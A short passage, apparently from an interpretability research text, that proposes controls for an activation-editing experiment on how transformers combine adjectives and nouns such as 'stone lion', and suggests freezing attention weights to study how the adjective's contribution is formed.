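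The edit needs several controls. A change of the same length taken from an unrelated pair of adjectives should fail. Editing only the noun's token would test whether the adjective's contribution has reached the noun, since an early edit can succeed just by changing the adjective's own token. After a successful edit, the vectors in each later layer should match those from a real run on "stone lion". If only the final embedding matched, the edit might have produced it through a computation the model does not normally use, a possibility that Barez and colleagues raise for steering in general.

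The experiment would not show how the model builds the contribution. To investigate that, one could process "stone lion" with the attention weights held at their values for "old lion". If the embedding hardly changed, the choice of adjective would matter mainly through what the tokens pass to one another, not how strongly they attend to one another. A transformer with mean pooling would be linear in its words if its attention weights and rescaling were fixed and its feed-forward steps were linear. The rescaling and feed-forward steps would need similar tests.
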